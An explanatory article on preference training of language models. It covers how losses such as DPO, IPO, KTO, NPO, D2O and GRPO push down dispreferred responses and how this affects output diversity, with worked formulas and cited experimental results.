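# Learning from dispreferred outputs: how negative examples in preference training affect alignment and output diversity

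## Preference training and how output diversity is measured

Preference training adjusts a language model using pairs of responses to the same prompt. A person, or another model acting as a grader, picks the better response in each pair. Training then raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and many methods do this partly by lowering the rejected response's probability. Developers apply preference training to models that already write fluently, to make them more helpful, more truthful and less harmful, which is roughly what the field means by better aligned.

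Rejected responses are unusual training material because they show a model what not to say. A central question is whether learning from them can improve a model's behavior without making its output repetitive. Models tend to produce less varied output after preference training, but the rejected responses are only one possible cause. The mathematical objective, the choice of response pairs and the supervised training that comes first can each reduce variety too. Separating these causes requires a clear understanding of the training and a careful definition of "varied".

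### A model as a distribution over responses

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step a neural network takes the prompt and the text so far and computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the denominator sums the same quantity over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Before sampling, users can divide all the logits by a number called the temperature. Values above one flatten the distribution, which makes rare tokens more likely, and values below one sharpen it.

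A whole response has a probability too. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, write it for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ as the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{|y|} \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the policy, which is the model under training regarded as a distribution over responses.

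Probabilities sum to 1, so lowering the probability of one output raises the probability of others. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If training cuts the last logit to −2, that token's probability falls to 0.01 and the other two rise to 0.72 and 0.27, even though their logits haven't changed. The same is true of whole responses. A negative gradient, meaning an update that explicitly lowers the probability of a given response, must raise the probability of other responses, but it doesn't specify which ones. In a real network, unlike in this example, all the logits depend on shared parameters, so an update aimed at one also changes the others.

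### The stages of training

During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Next comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect example responses and training only raises the probability of those responses. Preference training and reinforcement learning follow, and in these stages training can also lower the probability of a response.

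OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), set the pattern for preference training. The team hired 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations of good responses for a supervised training set of about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. They then used reinforcement learning on a further 31,000 prompts to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) later introduced DPO, a method that removes the separate reward model and trains the language model directly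 on the comparisons.

Recent recipes keep the order of the stages but replace much of the human labour. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, describe the stages behind Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the weights and the data. Its "Think" branch was trained first with SFT on about 2.3 million worked examples from two other language models, then with DPO on roughly 200,000 pairs, and finally with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on about 105,000 prompts. RLVR rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics. It is the second stage, after DPO, in which models learn from their failures, and it involves no human judgement of taste.

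### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred response. The rater, who sets the standard for which response is better, may be a person or a model. For example, a GPT model judged some of the pairs for Olmo 3's "Instruct" branch. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to human values in general. However, they found that labellers who had produced no training data favoured the new model at about the same rate as those who had.

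To get from individual choices to something a computer can optimise, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each item has a hidden score, or strength, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) puts it, and that the chance of one item beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

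Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of three gives it 95%. Adding ten points to both scores leaves these probabilities unchanged. To train a reward model, developers adjust its scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under this formula, which means minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{dispreferred}})$ over the dataset.

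*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) points out that the model gives the probability that one response is preferred over another, but not how strongly it is preferred. The data records a pair the same way whether the losing response is slightly wordy or gives dangerous medical advice. Some dispreferred responses are good answers that were paired with better ones, and training makes them less likely even though a user might have been glad to see them.

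### The reference model and the KL penalty

A reward model is an imperfect copy of its raters, and a policy that chases its scores without restraint can end up producing text that the reward model overrates. The usual safeguard is a reference model, a frozen copy of the policy that developers normally take at the end of SFT. Training then maximises the reward minus a charge for moving away from that copy:

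$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how heavily the divergence is penalised.

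Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to text where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by stopping the policy from collapsing onto single high-reward answers. The second reason is disputed, and a small calculation suggests why. Suppose a policy gives the same response every time, and the reference model gives that response one time in eight. The divergence is $\ln 8$, about 2.1. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) sets $\beta$ to 0.05, which makes the penalty for complete repetition only about 0.1 points of reward. The penalty for repeating a long response word for word is much larger, because the reference model gives any exact wording of it a far smaller probability. Some developers, including Olmo 3's, now leave the penalty out of the last stage of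 training.

### On-policy and off-policy data

Razin and colleagues call preference data on-policy when the model being trained generated the candidate responses, and off-policy when the responses come from a static dataset. Pairs generated by the SFT model are on-policy at the first step of training but become increasingly off-policy as the policy changes, unless the current policy generates new ones. RLHF samples new responses throughout training, but DPO in its original form did not. Rafailov and colleagues expected users to reuse public preference datasets. When the model that had written the responses was unavailable, they advised first running SFT on the preferred responses to bring the reference model closer to the data.

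The distinction matters especially for negative examples. Lowering the probability of a response that the model gives one time in ten frees at most a tenth of the total probability for other responses. If the model would almost never have given the response, lowering its probability frees almost nothing, but the update still changes the parameters.

### Within one prompt and across prompts

A model can be repetitive in two ways. It may give versions of the same answer each time it is asked a question, or it may answer different questions in a similar way, such as with the same stock opening and moral. Kirk and colleagues define a measure for each. They drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. For per-prompt diversity, they scored each set of 16 and averaged the scores. For across-prompt diversity, they took the first response to every prompt and scored those 500 as one set.

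Sameness across prompts predates preference training. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) showed a chatbot whose most likely reply was "I don't know" whether it was asked "What are you doing?", its name or its age. The chatbot was trained only to make its training text probable, with no rejected responses, and a safe reply fits almost any prompt.

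### Five responses to one prompt

A made-up example illustrates the measures. The prompt is "Name a mammal that lives in the sea", and a model gives five responses: "An orca", "An orca", "A killer whale", "A grey seal" and "A tuna". An orca and a killer whale are the same animal, and the last response is wrong because a tuna is a fish.

| Measure | What it compares | All five | The four correct ones |
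|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | exact wordings | 1.33 | 1.04 |
| Distinct-1 | single words | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Distinct-2 | pairs of adjacent words | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean embedding distance | meanings | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Vendi score | meanings | 2.59 | 1.75 |

Entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, measures how evenly probability is spread and is zero when one output is certain. The wordings in the example have shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives 1.33 with natural logarithms. Researchers often compute entropy from the model's next-token probabilities instead. This is a different quantity, because it may be high at every token even when the finished outputs all feature the same orca. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) separated the diversity of token predictions from that of finished outputs and found that SFT and reward-based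 training affect the two differently.

The distinct n-grams metric counts the different runs of $n$ words in a text. Li and colleagues divided the number of different single words (distinct-1) or word pairs (distinct-2) by the total number of words. The example has twelve words, eight of them different, and six different pairs. Longer texts repeat common words more, so they score lower even when they are no less diverse. A later version, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams, corrects for this by dividing instead by the number of different n-grams expected from random draws from the vocabulary at the same length.

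Researchers measure diversity of meaning with sentence embeddings. A separate network converts each response into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together. The mean embedding distance is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of responses. The table is based on an ideal network that returns a similarity of 1 for the same animal and 0 for different ones, so three of the ten pairs have distance 0, seven have distance 1, and the mean is 0.7. Real networks return values in between.

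The Vendi score expresses much the same information as a number of outputs. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed the idea from ecology, where the exponential of the entropy of a population gives an effective number of species. They put the similarities between all $n$ responses into a matrix $K$, divide it by $n$, and take its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which describe how much of the sample lies along each independent direction of variation. These sum to one, so they have an entropy:

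$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

The Vendi score is 1 for identical responses and $n$ for wholly dissimilar ones. In the example, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the shares of the three animals, and the score of 2.59 means the sample is about as varied as two and a half unrelated answers. The score is attractive because it grows in proportion to the number of meanings. If a large sample divides evenly among two, four or eight unrelated meanings, the Vendi score is 2, 4 or 8, while the mean distance rises only from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.88. However, agreement between the two measures is weak evidence when both use the same embeddings, as Karouzos and colleagues note of their own results.

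Diversity of wording and diversity of meaning can change in opposite directions. On creative-writing prompts, Olmo 3's Think model had an adjusted distinct n-gram score of 0.80, compared with 0.23 for its base model, but a mean embedding distance of 0.20, compared with 0.54. Its stories were more varied in wording but more alike in meaning. Someone who measured only wording would have concluded that training made the model more diverse. Kirk and colleagues also measure logical diversity, using a classifier to check pairs of sentences for contradictions, which count as variety, and entailments, which count as a lack of it.

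### Variety that consists of mistakes

The scores in the table don't account for whether an answer is correct. Without the tuna, the Vendi score drops from 2.59 to 1.75 and the mean distance from 0.70 to 0.50, even though tuna is a wrong answer to a request for a sea mammal. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of random tokens, which are as diverse as text can be but useless. It proposes measuring effective semantic diversity, which in its simplest form is the number of valid responses with different meanings divided by the total number of responses. The example has two such responses, the orca and the seal, out of five, so it scores 0.4.

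Karouzos and colleagues instead separate the two parts by computing the mean embedding distance over all responses and again over the correct ones. They treat the difference as variety that came from errors. Only a fall in the second figure is real narrowing. The method depends on a reliable check of correctness, which exists for programs and sums. For stories, Shypula and colleagues used a language model to filter for quality, so the result depends on that model's preferences. If it gives odd stories low scores, few stories from a model that writes them will pass the filter.

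### Pass@k

Much of the research on mathematics and code uses no direct measure of diversity at all. It uses pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by generating $n$ samples for each problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and counting the $c$ that pass:

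$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ samples picked from the $n$ are all wrong. With the five sea mammals and $k=2$, the estimate is 1 because only one response is wrong, so any two samples include a correct one. The simpler formula $1-(1-c/n)^k$ gives 0.96, and its estimates are too low on average when $k>1$.

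How much the score grows with $k$ reflects the diversity of a model's outputs. A model that always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the others scores 50% at both $k=1$ and $k=5$. A model with an even chance of solving any problem on each sample also scores 50% at $k=1$, but 97% at $k=5$. Chen and colleagues' model, Codex, solved 28.8% of problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. For one smaller version, the best temperature rose from 0.2 at $k=1$ to 0.8 at $k=100$, because more varied samples are more likely to include a correct one.

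Still, pass@k is only indirect evidence of diversity. Five copies of the correct answer "An orca" would score a perfect 1 at every $k$, and any gain in plain accuracy raises the score whether or not the answers vary. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) reports both token entropy and the gap between pass@k and pass@1 for three models that had undergone light, moderate and excessive SFT. Token entropy fell at each step, from 0.281 to 0.184 to 0.024. The gap widened from 13.7 to 15.3 points before shrinking to 11.2, so the two measures suggest opposite changes in diversity between light and moderate SFT.

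*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) measures diversity directly with diff@k, the average number of different final answers among $k$ samples, alongside pass@k. Diff@k is most informative on problems the model has not yet solved, where pass@k is zero however varied the wrong answers are. Variety is still useful on these problems because a model that keeps trying new answers may eventually reach the right one, unlike a model that repeats the same mistake.

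## The loss functions that push responses down

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a loss function, whose gradient sets the direction and size of each update. In a preference pair, $y_w$ denotes the preferred response and $y_l$ the dispreferred one. Most methods move the parameters against $\nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$, the direction that would make the dispreferred response more likely, but they differ in how heavily they weight that move. In most of them the weight fades or drops to zero as training proceeds, while in the crudest it stays constant and the model's outputs degenerate.

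### Unlikelihood training

Welleck and colleagues introduced an early form in 2019, in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, to stop models from repeating themselves. Ordinary training reduces $-\log p$ for the correct next token. Unlikelihood training adds a term for each unwanted token $c$:

$$-\log\left(1 - p(c)\right)$$

The method was meant to make output more varied. The unwanted tokens were mainly ones that had already appeared in the text, so no raters were needed. The gradient of the added term with respect to the token's logit is $p(c)$, so the push on a token shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01 as its probability falls from 0.5 to 0.01.

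### The DPO gradient

Rafailov and colleagues started from the RLHF objective, the reward minus a KL penalty. For any reward function $r$, this objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response and scales it up or down according to the reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the results sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

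$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ is impractical because it sums over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains depends on a single number, the gap $h$, which measures how far the policy has moved towards the preferred response and away from the dispreferred one:

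$$h = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta h)$$

The derivative of $-\log \sigma(t)$ is $-\sigma(-t)$, and the reference probabilities are constants, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\beta h)\left[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

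Training moves against this gradient, so it pushes the preferred response up and the dispreferred one down with equal weight. The factor $\sigma(-\beta h)$ is the probability that the dispreferred response would beat the preferred one under the policy's implied rewards. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so $h$ is zero and the factor is one half. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor falls to 0.27 when the gap $h$ reaches 10 and to 0.05 when it reaches 30. Small changes per token can produce gaps this large, since cutting the probability of every token in a 300-token response by a tenth lowers the response's log-probability by about 32.

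When Rafailov and colleagues removed the factor, every pair kept pushing at full strength, and the language model could degenerate. But the factor depends only on the gap. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) point out in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* that adding the same constant to both log-probabilities leaves the DPO loss unchanged. Once the gap is wide, the loss does not restore probability that both responses have lost.

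### IPO and SLiC-HF: stopping at a set gap

DPO's weight shrinks but never reaches zero. As a result, if raters always prefer one response to another, the optimal DPO policy gives the loser zero probability however large $\beta$ is, as Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. This happens because the Bradley-Terry model can match the raters' choices only with an infinite difference in reward. Such one-sided records are common in practice, since a response that people would prefer 20% of the time may easily lose its only comparison in the dataset. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF suffers less from this because its separate reward model usually underfits the data and never reaches infinite scores.

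Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the logarithm with a squared distance from a fixed target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The push is proportional to the remaining distance to the target. It reverses past the target, so training raises the probability of the dispreferred response again after an overshoot.

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, use a hinge, a loss that is flat beyond a chosen margin $\delta$:

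$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC}} = \max\left(0,\ \delta - \log \pi(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\right) - \lambda \log \pi(y_{\text{target}} \mid x)$$

The push stays constant until the preferred response leads by $\delta$, then drops to zero. The second term is ordinary supervised training on a good response, which keeps the policy near the SFT model without a reference copy in memory. Because the hinge compares raw probabilities, a pair that the SFT model already separates by $\delta$ gets no push.

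The table gives the push on the dispreferred response as a share of its starting value, with $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO and IPO and $\delta = 1$ for SLiC-HF. It assumes the reference model assigns both responses the same probability.

| Gap $h$ | DPO | IPO | SLiC-HF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.54 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.09 | −5.00 | 0 |

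DPO still pushes with three quarters of its initial strength at the gap where IPO stops, so the same $\beta$ has quite different effects in the two methods.

The original evidence for IPO comes from toy problems. With two possible responses, a uniform reference model and a rater who always prefers the first, DPO ends up always giving the first response. IPO gives it 62% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 99% at $\beta = 0.1$. Simulations with three options showed the same contrast, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to future work. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also attributes DPO's weakness to its implied reward, which has no upper limit and can overwhelm the KL penalty.

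Zhao and colleagues trained language models on summaries of Reddit posts, using 64,000 human comparisons of summaries that other models had written. Further SFT on the preferred summaries alone raised the model's win rate against human references from 45% to 52%, according to a ranking model. Applying the SLiC-HF loss directly to the pairs raised it to 83%, though that figure is somewhat inflated because the same ranking model chose which checkpoint to report. The summaries also grew from 24 words to 41, and their length kept increasing during training even as the loss fell. A hinge stops the push from each pair separately, which doesn't guarantee that the model as a whole stops changing.

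*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, by Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, treats the shape of the loss as one of several design choices, along with the policy used to normalise the log-probabilities and the source of the sampled responses. Another choice is how to weight the negatives. *HPS* (2025) starts from several dispreferred responses per prompt and gives the largest penalties to "hard" ones, which closely resemble the preferred response but are still worse or harmful. This sharpens fine distinctions when the labels are right, but raters are most likely to mislabel close pairs, so the largest penalties can also fall on responses that were actually better.

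### KTO: good and bad labels without pairs

Pairs are expensive to collect, whereas many products already gather thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *KTO* (2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each response. The name refers to prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. *MR-Align* (2025), which applies KTO to factual accuracy, writes the loss as the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$, where $v$ is the value of a response. With $r = \log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the standard value function is

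$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\left(\beta(r - z_0)\right) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\left(\beta(z_0 - r)\right) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ estimates the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Developers can set $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ separately to give one kind of label more weight.

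For an undesirable response, differentiating KTO's loss gives a downward push of $\lambda_U \beta\, \sigma(t)(1 - \sigma(t))$, with $t = \beta(z_0 - r)$. The push starts at its maximum, a quarter of $\lambda_U \beta$, and shrinks as the response becomes either very unlikely or strongly favoured by the policy. DPO, by contrast, pushes hardest on the pairs whose order the model gets most wrong. KTO's weighting partly protects against mislabelled examples, but it may also leave persistent bad behaviour in place.

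*KTO* reports results that match or exceed those of paired methods. Guo and colleagues got less stable results when they trained Pythia-6.9B, an open model, on about 170,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which they split into single labelled responses. With $\beta = 0.1$, the average response length under KTO rose from 114 to 236 during training, and the win rate against the dataset's preferred responses fell by 6.6%.

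### Gradient ascent and NPO: bad examples alone

Developers sometimes have only examples of what a model shouldn't produce. In machine unlearning, for instance, the aim is to remove private or copyrighted text that a model has memorised. The obvious approach is to reverse ordinary training and minimise the log-probability of the unwanted text, which researchers call gradient ascent:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

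This loss has no lower limit. For a single token with probability $p$, its gradient with respect to the logit is $1 - p$, which grows as the token becomes less likely, the reverse of unlikelihood training. A token whose probability is already 0.01 still gets a gradient of 0.99. At that point the gradient does little except disturb the shared parameters.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, measured the damage on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on all 200, then tried to make it forget some of them. Ideally, the model would then behave as if it had never seen those authors. With gradient ascent, forgetting improved briefly, then both forgetting and general ability collapsed, and the model produced gibberish. In the easiest task, forgetting 1% of the authors, the best result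 came at the sixth update. Stopping early might rescue a run, but the best stopping point varied between cases with no clear pattern.

Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), is the DPO loss with the preferred response deleted:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

NPO's gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by $2\sigma(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)})$. This weight is 1 at the start, so the two methods are initially identical. With $\beta = 0.1$, it falls to 0.54 once the response's log-probability has dropped by 10, and to 0.09 after a drop of 30. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple logistic model, the parameters' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but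 only logarithmically under NPO.

On TOFU, NPO worked best when combined with ordinary training on the material to be kept. Of the methods tested, only this combination convincingly forgot 10% of the authors while preserving most of the model's general ability. Giving more weight to the material to be kept also improved forgetting, up to a point, perhaps because it preserved the normal form of an answer while NPO removed the facts. When asked about a forgotten author, the model gave fluent but false answers, whereas gradient ascent tends to produce repeated words. Such answers count as success in unlearning, since a model that had never seen the authors would also guess, but they would be a fault in an assistant. The NPO loss does not specify a better answer.

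### D2O: contrasting bad responses with the model's own

Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O) fills that gap with responses from the model itself. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, were worried about the preferred responses in safety datasets. Many were barely safer than the responses they had beaten, and some were toxic, so DPO would make toxic text more likely. Their method keeps the human-labelled bad response and replaces the preferred one with an average over $K$ self-generated responses $y_1, \dots, y_K$:

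$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{D2O}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)} - \alpha \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The general form allows different reference models for the two terms, but the experiments used the original model for both. As in DPO, the push on the bad response fades when the two sides separate. Each of the $K$ self-generated responses gets only $1/K$ of the upward pull, so a harmful one does limited damage.

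In their main experiment, Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, on 14,016 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with human safety labels. They set $K = 11$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$, and compared D2O with ten other training methods, including SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model. Two reward models scored harmfulness and helpfulness on 1,582 test prompts, and GPT-4 compared each model's responses with Alpaca's. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, to check for lost capabilities.

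| Method | Training responses | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Wins over Alpaca, % | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | none | 1.36 | −11.86 | – | 38.61 |
| Safe SFT | human preferred | −0.35 | −12.18 | 35.08 | 33.20 |
| Self-Align SFT | self-generated | −1.44 | −13.53 | 40.71 | 27.03 |
| Gradient ascent | human dispreferred | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.13 | 38.63 |
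| IPO | human pairs | 0.55 | −12.21 | 24.40 | 38.53 |
| SLiC-HF | human pairs | −1.40 | −12.61 | 39.25 | 38.66 |
| SimPO | human pairs | −0.57 | −2.98 | 28.70 | 38.41 |
| DPO | human pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.43 | 38.61 |
| DPO-AIF | synthetic pairs with GPT-3.5 labels | −0.73 | −10.43 | 45.45 | 38.79 |
| DPO-Semi | human dispreferred, self-generated preferred | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.40 | 38.64 |
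| DPO-Full | full human dataset | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40.20 | 37.76 |
| D2O | human dispreferred, self-generated average | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.82 | 38.66 |

D2O had the lowest harmfulness and the most wins, with no loss on MMLU, and it beat DPO trained on about 300,000 human-labelled responses. Two human annotators who rated 600 responses also found it the least harmful of three models and about as helpful as DPO-Full. However, its helpfulness score was 1.3 points lower than the original model's. Ties are frequent in the GPT-4 comparison, so a win rate below 50% doesn't mean that a method made Alpaca worse.

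Some of the baselines are weaker tests than they appear. Duan and colleagues say that gradient ascent suffered catastrophic unlearning, but its scores are almost the same as Alpaca's on every measure, so it seems to have changed the model very little. A more useful comparison is D2O without the self-generated responses, which reduces to the NPO loss. Harmfulness then reached only −0.91 and helpfulness fell to −13.49. Contrasting the negative examples with the model's own text made them considerably more effective.

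DPO-Semi used the same responses as D2O but trained on them as separate pairs, so comparing the two isolates the effect of averaging. Averaging lowered harmfulness by another 1.3 points but lowered helpfulness by the same amount, which looks more like a trade-off than a clear gain. Sampling new responses during training instead of beforehand made almost no difference.

The most revealing ablation removed the varied instructions, some of them moral, that Duan and colleagues had used to make the model's self-generated responses safer and more diverse. Harmfulness was then 1.09, barely below Alpaca's 1.36. So the method also depends on a positive signal, a written request to behave well, even though its only human labels are negative. The prompted responses were also less varied than the human pairs, with a Self-BLEU (a measure of shared wording) of 30 compared with 21. The results table includes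 no measure of how varied the trained model's output was.

On a second model, Phi-3-mini, the team added high-quality positive responses that GPT-4o had filtered. Harmfulness hardly changed, going from −15.13 to −15.35, but helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78. This fits the idea that negative examples remove harmful behavior and positive ones show the model what a useful answer looks like.

### Later tests of learning mostly from bad examples

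In 2025, Guo and colleagues tested training on almost only negative examples by discarding 99% of the desirable responses from the Anthropic data. KTO's win rate was 23%, and the model produced many repeated and meaningless tokens. Raising $\beta$ a hundredfold didn't fix the problem. When they discarded 99% of the undesirable responses, KTO's win rate was 48%.

Their own method, proximalized preference optimization (PRO), did even worse at first, with a win rate of 6%. PRO adds a penalty that covers the total probability of all responses outside the dataset, which limits how much of the freed probability can move to them. Increasing the penalty's weight sevenfold raised the win rate to 57%, slightly above the 53% that PRO achieved with the full dataset. Training can therefore use data with far more bad examples than good ones, but only with a much stronger penalty than balanced data needs.

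*Emergent Alignment* (2026) adds a small DPO term to supervised training to steer a model away from misaligned answers. Attempts with the supervised loss alone failed. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that negative feedback is structurally better than positive feedback. On this view, prohibitions are finite, so training on them can converge, while there is always a response that people would like more. The essay cites D2O, NPO, KTO and training on wrong answers in mathematics as evidence. The first three support the argument less than the essay suggests, because KTO also uses good labels, D2O needed self-generated responses and moral instructions, and NPO worked best alongside training on text worth keeping.

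### REINFORCE and GRPO: below-average samples

In reinforcement learning nobody has to supply a dispreferred response, because the algorithm compares the scores of the policy's own samples. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, show how this creates a negative gradient in REINFORCE, the basic algorithm of the family. Each update moves the parameters $\theta$ by

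$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\bar{r}(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar{r}$ is the reward after normalisation across the batch. Normalising subtracts the average, so a below-average response has a negative $\bar{r}$, and the update lowers its probability. A mediocre response may gain probability in a poor batch and lose it in a good one.

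The subtraction reduces noise but, apart from a change of scale, leaves the expected update the same. With raw rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, REINFORCE would only push up correct answers, and wrong ones would lose probability because the total must stay at one. This equivalence holds only for on-policy samples. With a fixed dataset, explicitly pushing down bad responses changes the outcome of training.

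Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, draws a group of responses to one prompt and compares them with each other:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The advantage $A_i$ replaces $\bar{r}$ in the update. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If seven are correct, the single wrong answer gets −2.65. GRPO thus pushes wrong answers down hardest on problems the model usually solves. If all eight answers are wrong, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

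Two things limit how far the loss pushes a response down. Once a response becomes unlikely, it stops appearing in the samples, so the policy no longer trains on it. GRPO and the widely used algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) also reuse each sample for several updates and clip the change in its probability. Once the probability of a poor sample has fallen by a set fraction, often 20%, the loss stops pushing it down until the policy generates new responses.

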